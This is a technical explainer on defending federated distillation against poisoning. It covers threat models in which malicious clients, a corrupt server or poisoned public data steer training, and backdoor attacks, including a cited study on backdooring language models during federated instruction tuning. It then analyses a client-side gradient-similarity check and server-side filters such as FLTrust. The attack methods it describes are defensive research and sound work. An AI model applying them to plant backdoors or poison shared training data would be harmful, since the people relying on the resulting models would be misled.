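# Checking distillation updates against a client's own gradient in federated learning, and what happens when public data is untrusted

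## What is exchanged in federated distillation, and who can tamper with it?

Federated learning lets several clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies, train machine-learning models together without sharing their own data. In the standard method, federated averaging, a server sends the same model to every client, each client trains it on local data and returns the updated parameters, and the server averages them to produce the model for the next round. In federated distillation, clients send predictions instead of parameters. Each client runs its own model on a shared set of inputs, called the public data. A server combines the predictions, and each client then trains its model to match the combined predictions.

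A client that trains on the combined predictions lets other participants influence its model, and some of them may be malicious. One defence is the gradient check. Before updating its model, the client compares the change that the combined predictions would make with the change that its own labelled data would make. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of this defence separately. No published study seems to have tested the check with deliberately poisoned public data, so claims about that case rest on derivation and on experiments in related settings.

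### One round of training

Distillation is older than its federated use. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher", or of several teachers averaged together. A classifier's last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

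$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T=4$. A higher temperature raises the smaller probabilities, which show what classes the teacher tends to confuse. In one experiment, a student that never saw a handwritten 3 during distillation classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after the experimenters corrected a single bias term for that class. Predictions on one kind of input can thus teach a model about another kind, and federated distillation relies heavily on this.

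The main example here is *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), a method for clients that each build their own model. Before any collaboration, each client trains its model to convergence on a labelled public dataset and then on its private data. In each round, the server picks a random subset of the public inputs (5,000 in the experiments), and every client uploads its logits on them. The server averages these logits over the $m$ clients to get the consensus prediction, $\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k f_k(x)$. Each client downloads the consensus, trains on the public inputs to bring its own outputs closer to it, and then makes a few training passes over its private data.

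In one of Li and Wang's tests, ten clients had to sort images into broad groups such as "large carnivores", but each had training images of only one animal per group. A client whose only large carnivores were wolves, for example, also had to recognise lions as large carnivores, which it could not learn from its own labels. The data was non-IID, meaning that the clients' datasets came from different distributions. Across Li and Wang's experiments, collaboration raised test accuracy by an average of 20% over what each client achieved alone.

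Itahara, Nishio and colleagues proposed DS-FL in *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* (2020). It needs no labels on the public data. Clients upload probabilities, and the server averages them, then sharpens the average by passing it through a softmax at temperature 0.1 before sending it back. An average of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 becomes roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The server sharpens the average because clients with different data disagree, so the plain average can be nearly flat and give a student model almost no information about the right class.

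*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) also uses unlabelled public data, but it is designed to resist hostile clients. For each public input, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most, discards the predictions furthest from the mean along that direction, and averages the rest. Clients then train on their private data and the newly labelled public data together, whereas clients in FedMD and DS-FL alternate between the two.

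### The distillation loss and the two gradients

To say how far a client is from the consensus, most methods use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\bar p(x)$ for the consensus on public input $x$, as probabilities, and $q(x)$ for the client's own prediction. Then

$$D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i \bar p_i \log\frac{\bar p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Some implementations use the mean absolute difference between logits instead, and DS-FL uses cross-entropy, which gives the same gradient as KL because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the client's model.

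A client with parameters $\theta$ therefore has two losses and two gradients. The local gradient comes from a batch $B$ of its own labelled examples, the distillation gradient from a batch $S$ of public inputs:

$$g_{loc} = \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} -\log q_y(x), \qquad g_{KD} = \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} D_{KL}\big(\bar p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big).$$

Training moves $\theta$ a small step against the gradient. Some methods add the losses with a weight $\lambda$ on distillation, so the client steps against $g_{loc} + \lambda g_{KD}$. FedMD and DS-FL take the local and distillation steps in turn. Either way, the client computes both gradients on its own machine and can compare them, which is all the gradient check requires.

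It helps to open up $g_{KD}$ a little. Hinton and colleagues show that the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, where $p_i$ is the target probability. At $T=1$ the chain rule then gives

$$g_{KD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} J(x)^{\top}\big(q(x) - \bar p(x)\big),$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the client's logits with respect to its parameters at input $x$. Someone who falsifies predictions can change only $\bar p$. Someone who chooses the public inputs changes $J$, changes $q$, and changes what honest clients will predict, all at once.

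### Why clients agree to this

Li and Wang wanted participants to be free to design their own models. Hospitals may want models that fit their own specifications, and firms may not want to reveal theirs. Averaging parameters only makes sense when every participant uses the same architecture, whereas predictions over the same list of classes can be compared whatever model produced them.

The other main advantage of distillation is lower traffic. According to *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (Sattler, Marban and colleagues, 2020), the amount of data sent per round grows with the number of parameters in federated averaging, and with the number of public inputs times the number of classes in distillation. *Who to Trust?* (2025) calculates the traffic for a small language model with 4.3 million parameters and ten classes. Distillation sent about 2 MB per client over 25 rounds,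 against 172 MB over 5 rounds for SCAFFOLD, a method that exchanges model updates. With an image model and 100 classes, the relative gap was smaller, at 50 MB against 468 MB.

Keeping parameters private also limits what others can learn about a client's data, but some information still leaks. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) attacked FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus as a curious server, and recovered the mix of labels in a client's private data using only its predictions on public data. Sharing predictions instead of parameters can also reduce accuracy. With no attacker present, Chang and colleagues measured 80.1% accuracy for Cronus on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, compared with 88.4% for federated averaging and 66.8% for clients training alone.

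*Optimized Federated Knowledge Distillation with Distributed Neural Architecture Search* (2026) has each client pick an architecture that its hardware can run and exchange logits with the other clients. In *TallyTrain*, Achanta and Reed (2026) reduce the message to a single vote per public input, the index of the most probable class. On a 100-class image task split unevenly among ten clients, this beat FedMD by 1.35 percentage points with 1/400 of the traffic. FedMD's averaged predictions did slightly worse than no consensus, because poorly trained clients were confidently wrong. The public data in that test had labels and every client trained on them, which left less for a consensus to add. Even so, a consensus among honest clients can be harmful, so a client has some reason to check updates even when it trusts the others.

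### Three places to tamper

**Malicious clients.** A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, let such clients see the honest predictions first, collude, and submit any probability vector they like for each public input. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the clients, the consensus is

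$$\bar p = \alpha\,\bar p_{B} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar p_{H},$$

with $\bar p_B$ the average of the malicious predictions and $\bar p_H$ that of the honest ones. Two probability vectors can never be further apart than $\sqrt 2$, and so the attackers can shift the distillation gradient by at most $\sqrt 2\,C\alpha$, where $C$ depends on the model and the public data. Federated averaging has no such ceiling, since one client can send parameters large enough to put the average wherever it wants. In their experiment federated averaging collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise, while distillation lost only a little accuracy when 45% sent random labels. These were crude attacks, on clients with similar data and a student model that sat on the server, and the same authors went on to build better ones.

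The ceiling also depends on clients sending probabilities. FedMD averages raw logits, which are unbounded, so a single client that knew the others' scores could set the consensus to any value. Weighting schemes can create a similar weakness. *Dual-Distilled Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Adaptive Margins for Trainable Global Prototypes* (2025) treats higher variance in logits as a sign of confidence and gives those logits more weight, so a malicious client gains influence by sending extreme scores.

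When a server combines the submissions, an honest client receives only the consensus. It can tell that the consensus differs from its own prediction, but not whose submission moved it, or whether the disagreement comes from a malicious client or from an honest one whose training data includes lions. TallyTrain's peer-to-peer version is an exception because every client receives every vote.

**The server.** A corrupt server can change the aggregate without outvoting any clients. *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes a server that may return poisoned predictions in place of the true aggregate, which amounts to setting $\alpha = 1$ in the formula above. To a client, these predictions look like any other consensus, and it cannot recompute the aggregate because it does not have the other clients' predictions. In *SVAFD*, clients therefore do part of the aggregation themselves, and the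 server must supply a cryptographic proof that it did the rest correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has the same goal for ordinary federated learning and uses a public bulletin board on which clients or outside auditors can verify the aggregation. Such a proof covers only the computation, so a correct aggregate of honest predictions will pass even if the public inputs were bad to begin with.

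An attacker who controls the **public inputs** chooses what everyone is asked to predict on. The attacker might be whoever published the dataset, or someone who planted files where its compilers were likely to collect them. *EmInspector* (2024) describes a data provider that posts doctored images on public websites in the hope that clients will collect them. In that work the images end up in clients' private training sets, and the attack proved unstable, but doctored images could reach a shared public set the same way. The server could also be the attacker. Shi and colleagues note that it commonly selects the public samples for each round, so it can steer training without falsifying any predictions. Itahara and colleagues mentioned noise in the open data as a threat in 2020, along with corrupted predictions.

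The client can now inspect every public input, but it can't tell which are bad, because in DS-FL and Cronus the inputs have no labels and the consensus on them is exactly what honest clients computed. Roux and colleagues' ceiling also offers little assurance, because $C$ depends on the public data, which the attacker now chooses.

### What an attacker may be after

Poisoning means corrupting what a model learns from. Untargeted (or "availability") poisoning aims to lower accuracy across all inputs, while targeted poisoning aims to change the model's output only on inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model give the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) recounts the earliest example, in which the trigger was a white square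 in the corner of an image.

Chang and colleagues and Roux and colleagues both tested robustness by measuring overall test accuracy under untargeted attacks. A successful backdoor barely changes overall accuracy, so their results do not show that distillation resists backdoors.

### The assumption about local data

The gradient check uses $g_{loc}$ to judge what is good for the client, so the defence assumes that the client's own labelled data is clean. That assumption seems reasonable for a hospital whose own radiologists labelled its scans, but it is much weaker for a client that filled out its training set from the web. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studied language models that honest clients fine-tune together on unvetted data. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for a backdoor to start taking hold, and at 10%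 the backdoor worked more than 85% of the time while performance on the main task held up. *ProtegoFed* (2026) found existing defences ineffective when poisoned samples are scattered across all clients, though its own filter caught at least 92% of them.

Neither work concerns distillation, but the implication applies here too. If a client's private data already contains the trigger, $g_{loc}$ points partly towards the backdoor, and a consensus that pushes the model the same way will appear to agree with $g_{loc}$.

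## How does a client check a distillation update against its own gradient?

A client can tell whether a distillation step would help or harm its own task by comparing the distillation gradient with its local gradient. A short calculus argument shows why this comparison works and where it stops working.

### What the inner product guarantees

Let $L$ be the client's local loss, with gradient $g_{loc}$. A distillation step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_{KD}$. If the step is tiny, the local loss changes by about $-\eta\,(g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD})$, so it falls when the inner product $g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD}$ is positive and rises when it is negative.

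Real steps are not tiny, and the slope changes along the way. Suppose that $L$ has smoothness constant $\beta$, meaning that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most $\beta$ times that distance. Then

$$L(\theta - \eta g_{KD}) \;\le\; L(\theta) - \eta\,(g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD}) + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|g_{KD}\|^2 .$$

The last term shrinks with the square of $\eta$, so it matters less and less as steps get shorter. A positive inner product therefore guarantees a decrease whenever

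$$\eta < \frac{2\,(g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD})}{\beta\,\|g_{KD}\|^2}.$$

The guaranteed decrease is largest halfway to that limit, where it equals $c^2\|g_{loc}\|^2/(2\beta)$. Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The best step along the local gradient guarantees a decrease of $\|g_{loc}\|^2/(2\beta)$, so an update with cosine 0.5 guarantees a quarter of that decrease, and one with cosine 0.1 guarantees a hundredth.

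In practice the client can't calculate the safe step size, because nobody knows $\beta$ for a neural network. It also estimates $g_{loc}$ from only one batch, so noise can flip the sign of a small inner product. The client can still compute a score, but it then has to decide how to use it.

### The procedure and four responses

For each distillation step:

1. The client takes a batch $S$ of public inputs with their consensus predictions, and a batch $B$ of its own labelled examples.
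2. It computes $g_{loc}$ on $B$ at the current parameters.
3. It computes $g_{KD}$ on $S$ at the same parameters.
4. It computes the inner product $g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD}$ and the cosine $c$.
5. It turns $g_{KD}$ into a checked update $u$, using one of the responses below.
6. It steps against $u$, or against $g_{loc} + \lambda u$ if it trains on both losses at once.

The simplest response is to reject $g_{KD}$ when $c$ falls below a threshold, usually zero, and otherwise to use it unchanged. The client can also weight the update by the cosine, $u = \max(0, c)\,g_{KD}$, so that its influence fades as agreement weakens. Or it can project out the conflicting part. When the inner product is negative, it sets

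$$u = g_{KD} - \frac{g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD}}{\|g_{loc}\|^2}\,g_{loc},$$

which leaves an update exactly perpendicular to the local gradient. Finally, it can cap the length of the update at some maximum $M$, as FLTrust, a server-side filter for ordinary federated learning, does in a stricter form by rescaling every update to the length of a trusted one.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the client's own gradient is $g_{loc} = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. The update $(2, 1)$ has inner product $3\times2 + 4\times1 = 10$ and cosine 0.89, so the client accepts it. The update $(1, -2)$ has inner product $3 - 8 = -5$ and cosine $-0.45$, so the client either rejects it or projects it to $(1, -2) + 0.2\times(3, 4) = (1.6, -1.2)$.

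| Response | $g_{KD} = (2, 1)$ | $g_{KD} = (1, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reject below 0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Weight by cosine | (1.79, 0.89) | (0, 0) |
| Project | (2, 1) | (1.6, -1.2) |
| Cap length at 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.45, -0.89) |

Projection can leave most of an update intact. The projected update $(1.6, -1.2)$ has 89% of the original length. If the cosine is $c$, projection keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the length, which is over 99% at $c = -0.1$. The remainder may include any harm an attacker placed in directions that the local data does not measure. A projected step taken on its own can also raise the local loss slightly, because its first-order benefit is zero while the $\beta$ term in the bound remains.

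The projection formula comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced it as PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two tasks' gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad projects each onto the plane perpendicular to the other. They split CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, into 20 tasks. One network using PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, against 67.7% for training the tasks independently. On simulated robot-arm tasks, keeping only PCGrad's change to the gradient's direction did worse than the full method, and keeping only its change to the length did much worse.

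A client should project only $g_{KD}$, though. Yu and colleagues want every task to improve, and their convergence theorem concerns the sum of the losses. A client cares only about its local loss, and an attacker may have partly shaped the distillation loss. In the example, projecting both gradients would turn $g_{loc}$ into $(4, 2)$, and the first-order progress on the local loss would drop from 25 to 20. If $g_{KD}$ pointed exactly opposite to $g_{loc}$, both projections would be zero and training would stop. Yu and colleagues consider this case unlikely with noisy batches, but an attacker could try to cause it.

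*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) questions whether removing the conflicting part of a gradient is always right, because PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and, with several tasks, works well only if it projects their gradients in random order. A client with a single distillation gradient doesn't have to choose an order, but it still has no proof that the perpendicular remainder is worth keeping.

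### A combined step tolerates some conflict

The derivation above applies directly when a client takes distillation steps on their own. If the client adds the two losses instead, which *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) presents as the general form of federated distillation, the local gradient is part of the same step and can absorb some conflict:

$$g_{loc}\cdot(g_{loc} + \lambda g_{KD}) = \|g_{loc}\|^2 + \lambda\,(g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD}).$$

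When the cosine is negative, this stays positive as long as

$$\lambda < \frac{\|g_{loc}\|}{|c|\,\|g_{KD}\|}.$$

For the update $(1, -2)$ the limit is $\lambda = 5$. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined step is $(4, 2)$, and its inner product with $g_{loc}$ is 20, compared with 25 for the local gradient alone. A client that rejects this update gives up whatever it could have learned from the consensus to avoid losing a fifth of its first-order progress. Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how often honest updates conflict with the local gradient.

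The tolerance depends on the update's length, which the cosine doesn't measure. The update $(6, -12)$ has the same cosine of $-0.45$, but the combined step $(9, -8)$ has an inner product of $-5$ with $g_{loc}$.

Yang, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge Distillation via Geometry Decoupling and Momentum-Aware Gradient Regulation*, prove the same inequality as a sufficient condition for a joint step to help the main task. They study distillation between unlike architectures, such as from a transformer to a convolutional network, with no federation and no attacker. They argue that severe conflict inevitably breaks the condition when the weight is fixed at 1. That seems too strong, because $|c|$ is at most 1, so the condition can fail at that weight only if the distillation gradient is at least as long as the local one. For the same reason, a length cap that keeps $\lambda\|u\|$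 below $\|g_{loc}\|$ guarantees that a small enough combined step lowers the local loss, whatever direction $u$ points in. But under that cap, a client whose local gradient is already close to zero can learn almost nothing from the others. This matters for FedMD, whose clients train to convergence before the first round.

Yang and colleagues consider their own bound too volatile from batch to batch to enforce. They instead keep a running average of the similarity between the two gradients, and reduce the weight of a sample's distillation loss when its similarity drops below that average. Adding this rule raised the student's accuracy from 80.54% to 81.80% in one test on CIFAR-100. The rule looks like a poor fit for a client under attack. If a poisoned consensus steadily opposes the local gradient, the average falls until the conflict counts as normal, and the formula restores the loss to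 full weight. This would take a few hundred steps with their default setting, in which the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step.

### What the rule guarantees over a whole run

So far the guarantees cover one step. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, extended them to a whole training run. In their setting a network has a main task and an auxiliary task, and the auxiliary task matters only as far as it helps the main one. A client is in the same position if it treats its local loss as the main task and distillation as the auxiliary one. In the notation used here, their update is

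$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(g_{loc} + \max(0, c)\,g_{KD}\big).$$

In the unweighted version, the client adds all of $g_{KD}$ when the cosine is not negative and ignores it otherwise. Du and colleagues used this version in most of their experiments because a noisy batch gives a more reliable estimate of the cosine's sign than of its value.

Their theorem is that the rule converges on the main loss if the steps are small enough. The inner product of the update with $g_{loc}$ is $\|g_{loc}\|^2$ plus a term that is never negative, so it is zero only where $g_{loc}$ is zero. Everywhere else, a small enough step reduces the main loss, and a classical result on steepest descent completes the proof. The theorem is stated for a local minimum, but the proof only shows convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, which could be a saddle point. The theorem also assumes exact gradients,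 which no client has.

The proof holds wherever the second vector comes from, even if it is not the gradient of any loss. This is very attractive for a defence, because the proof still applies when lying clients or a corrupt server made up the consensus.

How small a step is "small enough", however, depends on that second vector. Suppose $g_{KD} = (400, -299)$. Its inner product with $(3, 4)$ is $1200 - 1196 = 4$, so an unweighted check with a threshold of zero accepts it. The combined step is $(403, -295)$, and the smoothness bound guarantees a decrease only for step sizes less than 1/8,000 of what the local gradient alone would allow. A client with a fixed learning rate could badly overshoot. An attacker who falsifies probabilities cannot make $g_{KD}$ arbitrarily long, but one who picks the public inputs can look for inputs where the factor $J(x)$ in the distillation gradient is large.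 A length cap fixes this, so it makes sense to combine one with any of the other responses.

The theorem's biggest limitation is that it concerns only the main task's loss, which for a client is the loss on its own labelled training data. That loss doesn't cover classes missing from the data or images that contain a trigger, so an update can install a backdoor and satisfy the theorem at every step.

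The theorem also does not guarantee fast training. Du and colleagues constructed a main loss with a flat region and an auxiliary loss that pulls the parameters towards that region. The updates pass the check and keep lowering the main loss, but they lead into the flat region, where learning slows down. Du and colleagues meant the example as a warning about unlucky combinations of tasks, but an attacker could presumably try to cause the same slowdown deliberately.

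### What the experiments found

Du and colleagues first trained networks to recognise one ImageNet class, with a second class as the auxiliary task. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. With a dissimilar pair, plain joint training did worse than training on the main task alone. The check eventually recovered the lost performance, but it did not block the auxiliary task until around step 15,000, which would have been slow if the auxiliary task had been an attack.

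In the next experiment the main task was to classify handwritten digits, and the auxiliary task used the same digits rotated by a fixed angle. At 45 degrees the error was 2.15% for the main task alone, 2.36% for joint training and 2.10% with the check. At 135 degrees the errors were 2.11%, 2.50% and 2.37%, so the check removed only about a third of the error that joint training added. The differences are small, and the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.08 to 0.22 points.

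The experiment closest to federated distillation used 1,000 pairs of small grid worlds. In each pair, a teacher learned to collect rewards of 5 and 10 points, and a student then learned in a copy of the world without the 10-point rewards, so the teacher was right in some places and wrong in others. After 10,000 steps, a student learning from rewards alone scored a little over 1 point, one that only imitated the teacher scored 0, one that simply added the two gradients scored 1, and one that used the gradient check averaged 3. When the teacher was right everywhere, though, students using the check did worse than those that added the gradients, because noise led them to reject good advice.

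In the Atari game Breakout, the auxiliary loss was the KL divergence from a half-trained teacher. Students that always imitated the teacher learned fast at first but stopped improving below the level that ordinary training reached. With the cosine rule, the student also learned quickly at first, and it kept improving after the rule stopped using the auxiliary loss.

These teachers were at worst inaccurate, and none was designed to pass the check. The experiments are therefore evidence about unhelpful updates, and a client can't assume the results hold for adaptive attacks.

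### Choosing a threshold

A high cosine threshold discards the most useful updates. Du and colleagues note that an auxiliary gradient with cosine 1 only acts like a larger learning rate, and that most of the benefit comes from gradients that align imperfectly. Liu, Davison and Johns (2019), in *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning*, similarly reason that the best auxiliary task should have a cosine between 0 and 1. For example, a client whose data includes wolves but no other large carnivores would learn most from predictions about lions, but the gradient from those predictions may barely align with one computed on wolves.

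Cosines in large networks also tend to be small. Two random directions in a space of 4.3 million parameters typically have a cosine of around 0.0005 in magnitude, so a value of 0.02 can be a real signal. For the Atari games, Du and colleagues set thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02 and smoothed the cosine with a moving average that gave each new step a weight of only 0.1%. Smoothing makes the decision steadier, but a sudden poisoned batch then hardly changes the score.

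### Per batch, per sample or per layer

The score for a batch is an average over its public inputs, so a batch can pass even if it contains bad inputs. If nine inputs each have an inner product of 1 with $g_{loc}$ and the tenth has $-5$, the batch averages 0.4 and passes. A per-sample check would catch the tenth input, but single-sample scores are noisier, so the client would also reject more good inputs.

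Yang and colleagues limit the computation in per-sample checks by comparing gradients with respect to the logits instead of the parameters, so each comparison uses one number per class instead of one per parameter. For a labelled sample at temperature 1, the logit gradient is $q - y$ for the true label and $q - \bar p$ for distillation, where $q$ is the student's prediction, $y$ is 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, and $\bar p$ is the distillation target. Suppose the student predicts $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and the first class is correct. The label's gradient is then $(-0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. A target of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ gives a distillation gradient of $(-0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$, whose inner product with the label's gradient is 0.15. A target of $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ gives $(0.3, -0.4, 0.1)$ and an inner product of $-0.25$.

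Yang and colleagues call this a proxy for the parameter-level comparison, and in federated distillation it mostly fails to apply. It needs a label and a target for the same input, whereas a client has labels for its private inputs and a consensus for the public ones. Multiplying out the two gradients shows what goes missing:

$$g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD} = \frac{1}{|B||S|}\sum_{(x',y')\in B}\,\sum_{x\in S}\big(q(x')-y'\big)^{\top} J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}\big(q(x)-\bar p(x)\big).$$

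The middle factor, $J(x')J(x)^\top$, measures how much training on public input $x$ changes the output on private input $x'$. Logit gradients leave it out. When it is close to zero, even a completely wrong consensus on $x$ hardly affects the score. FedMD's public data has labels, so its clients could use the shortcut, but anyone who supplied poisoned inputs would also have supplied the labels.

The client can get the parameter-level scores with less computation. By the chain rule, the inner product for one public input equals $\big(J(x)\,g_{loc}\big)\cdot\big(q(x) - \bar p(x)\big)$, where $J(x)\,g_{loc}$ is the rate at which the logits change as the parameters move along $g_{loc}$. The client can estimate this rate by moving the parameters slightly along $g_{loc}$ and running the public batch through the network once more. This gives the sign of each input's inner product, which is all that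 a zero threshold requires. Cosines would also need the length of each input's gradient, which takes more computation.

A client can also score each layer of the network separately. The layers' inner products add up to the total inner product, so the total can't be negative if the client drops the distillation update only in layers where the inner product is negative. Averaging the layers' cosines, as Du and colleagues did for the Atari games, is less safe. If one layer has an inner product of 10 and a cosine of 0.2, and another has an inner product of $-1$ and a cosine of $-0.9$, the total is positive but the average cosine is negative. The total can also be negative when the average cosine is positive, and then the client would accept an update that raises its local loss.

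### Long updates, momentum and Adam

A client that takes many distillation steps in a row, as in FedMD, can check every step, or it can check only the total change $\Delta$ (the old parameters minus the new ones) at the end of the phase. The smoothness bound still applies with $\eta g_{KD}$ replaced by $\Delta$, but the penalty becomes $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, which may outweigh the inner product over many steps. For a long update, measuring the local loss before and after is more informative. This requires no gradients, though it only measures the effect on the same labelled data.

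The derivation also assumes that the client steps exactly against the gradient it checked, which most optimisers don't do. With momentum, each step includes a decaying sum of earlier gradients, so an update the client accepted earlier keeps moving the model after the client starts rejecting new ones. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, that sum can be ten times as large as a single gradient.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser, divides each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size, which changes the direction of the step. If $g_{loc} = (3, 4)$ again and the distillation gradient is $(3, -2)$, their inner product is $9 - 8 = 1$, so the client accepts the distillation gradient. But Adam's first step makes all coordinates equal in size, so the client steps against $(1, -1)$. The inner product of $(1, -1)$ with $g_{loc}$ is $-1$, so the step raises the local loss even though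 the gradient passed the check.

The available proofs do not settle this. Yu and colleagues pass the modified gradient to the optimiser and prove convergence on strongly convex losses for one form of momentum, but not for Adam. Du and colleagues recognise that switching an auxiliary loss on and off could disturb Adam's running estimates, but report no trouble in practice. It is safer to let the optimiser compute its step first, then test that step against $g_{loc}$ before applying it. The client should also keep separate optimiser statistics for the two losses, so that a rejected distillation gradient does not affect later local steps.

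### What the check costs

The check needs little extra computation or memory if the client already adds the two losses. Such a client already runs the network forwards and backwards on both batches, so it only has to store the two gradients separately and take their inner product. With 4.3 million parameters at four bytes each, the second gradient takes about 17 MB of memory.

A client that alternates between the losses has to compute an extra local gradient at each distillation step. This roughly doubles the computation in the distillation phase if the batches are the same size. The client could reuse one local gradient for several steps, but it might then judge later steps by an outdated gradient. Yang and colleagues describe comparing per-sample gradients across all parameters as requiring too much computation to be practical, but they give no timings, and their objection applies much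 less to one comparison per batch.

### Has anyone built it?

Two searches of a preprint archive turned up no federated distillation system in which clients run this exact check, but the search was narrow and such a system may well exist elsewhere. Of the nearest methods, *FedICT* (2023) weights clients' knowledge by cosine similarity, but it compares the class distributions of their data, and does so to train the global model. *Avoid Forgetting by Preserving Global Knowledge Gradients in Federated Learning* (2025) projects one gradient to fit another, but it adjusts the client's local gradient to agree with the global model. That helps when the shared knowledge is sound and the client's data is lopsided, but with a poisoned consensus it would discard the client's own evidence wherever the two disagreed.

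## How well have filters built on a trusted gradient worked?

Most of the evidence on gradient checks comes from ordinary federated learning, where a server uses a little trusted data to filter the parameter updates that clients send. The server checks updates against its own clean data, as a distillation client would, so findings about how much clean data is needed, and what happens when that data is unrepresentative, should apply fairly well to distillation.

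The results against attackers carry over less well to distillation. A server receives one update per client and can favour the good ones, whereas a distillation client gets a single update that already mixes everyone's predictions. Attackers in the ordinary setting can also send any vector, which they can't do by falsifying predictions. The clients in these experiments share no public inputs, so none of the attacks involves poisoning such inputs.

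### FLTrust step by step

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server's operator collect and label a small clean dataset, the root dataset. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The server sends the global model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the change in parameters, $g_i$.
2. The server trains the same model on the root dataset in the same way, which gives its own update $g_0$.
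3. The server gives each client a trust score $s_i = \max(0, c_i)$, where $c_i$ is the cosine similarity of $g_i$ and $g_0$.
4. It rescales every $g_i$ to the length of $g_0$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and adds the result to the global model:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i .$$

Suppose the server's update is $(3, 4)$ and three clients send $(4, 3)$, $(1, -2)$ and $(400, -299)$. Their trust scores are 0.96, 0 and 0.0016. Rescaling cuts the third update to length 5, and the weighted average is $(4.00, 2.99)$, almost exactly the first client's update.

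Because step 5 divides by total trust, only relative trust matters. If $(400, -299)$ were the only update, its score would cancel out and the server would take a full-length step along it, despite a cosine of almost zero. A distillation client has this problem because it receives only one consensus. It can use FLTrust's score and rescaling, but it has to multiply the update by the score without dividing by the total.

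The rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates more often come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the influence of malicious ones. A distillation client has no reason to lengthen short gradients, since its distillation gradient can be short because its predictions already match the consensus.

### The original results

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 30 to 100 clients, of which 20% were malicious, and a root dataset of 100 examples. They compared it with plain averaging and with three rules that use no trusted data. Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours, the trimmed mean drops the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and the median takes each parameter's middle value. For CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90% error, the results were:

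| Rule | Error, no attack | Error, attack designed for trimmed mean and median | Error, attack designed for FLTrust | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 51% | 58% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 69% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 75% | 82% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 20% | 2% |

On all six datasets, FLTrust's error under the untargeted attacks was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging with no attacker. The backdoor succeeded on at most 3% of triggered inputs.

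The adaptive attack designed for FLTrust assumes an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, every honest update and the server's own update, and who searches for the submissions that push the global model furthest in the wrong direction. FLTrust withstood this attack with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. But the search may not have been very good. It starts from the attack designed for the trimmed mean, and at the default settings both attacks left FLTrust with the same error, to two decimal places, on every dataset. Cao and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

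The adaptive attack was also untargeted. In the standard backdoor attack that was tested, malicious clients multiply their updates by the number of clients, usually 100, so that the backdoor survives averaging. FLTrust's rescaling undoes that multiplication whatever the direction of the update. The low backdoor figures are therefore partly evidence for limiting the length of updates, and they give little evidence of how well FLTrust would stop a backdoor designed to agree with the trusted update.

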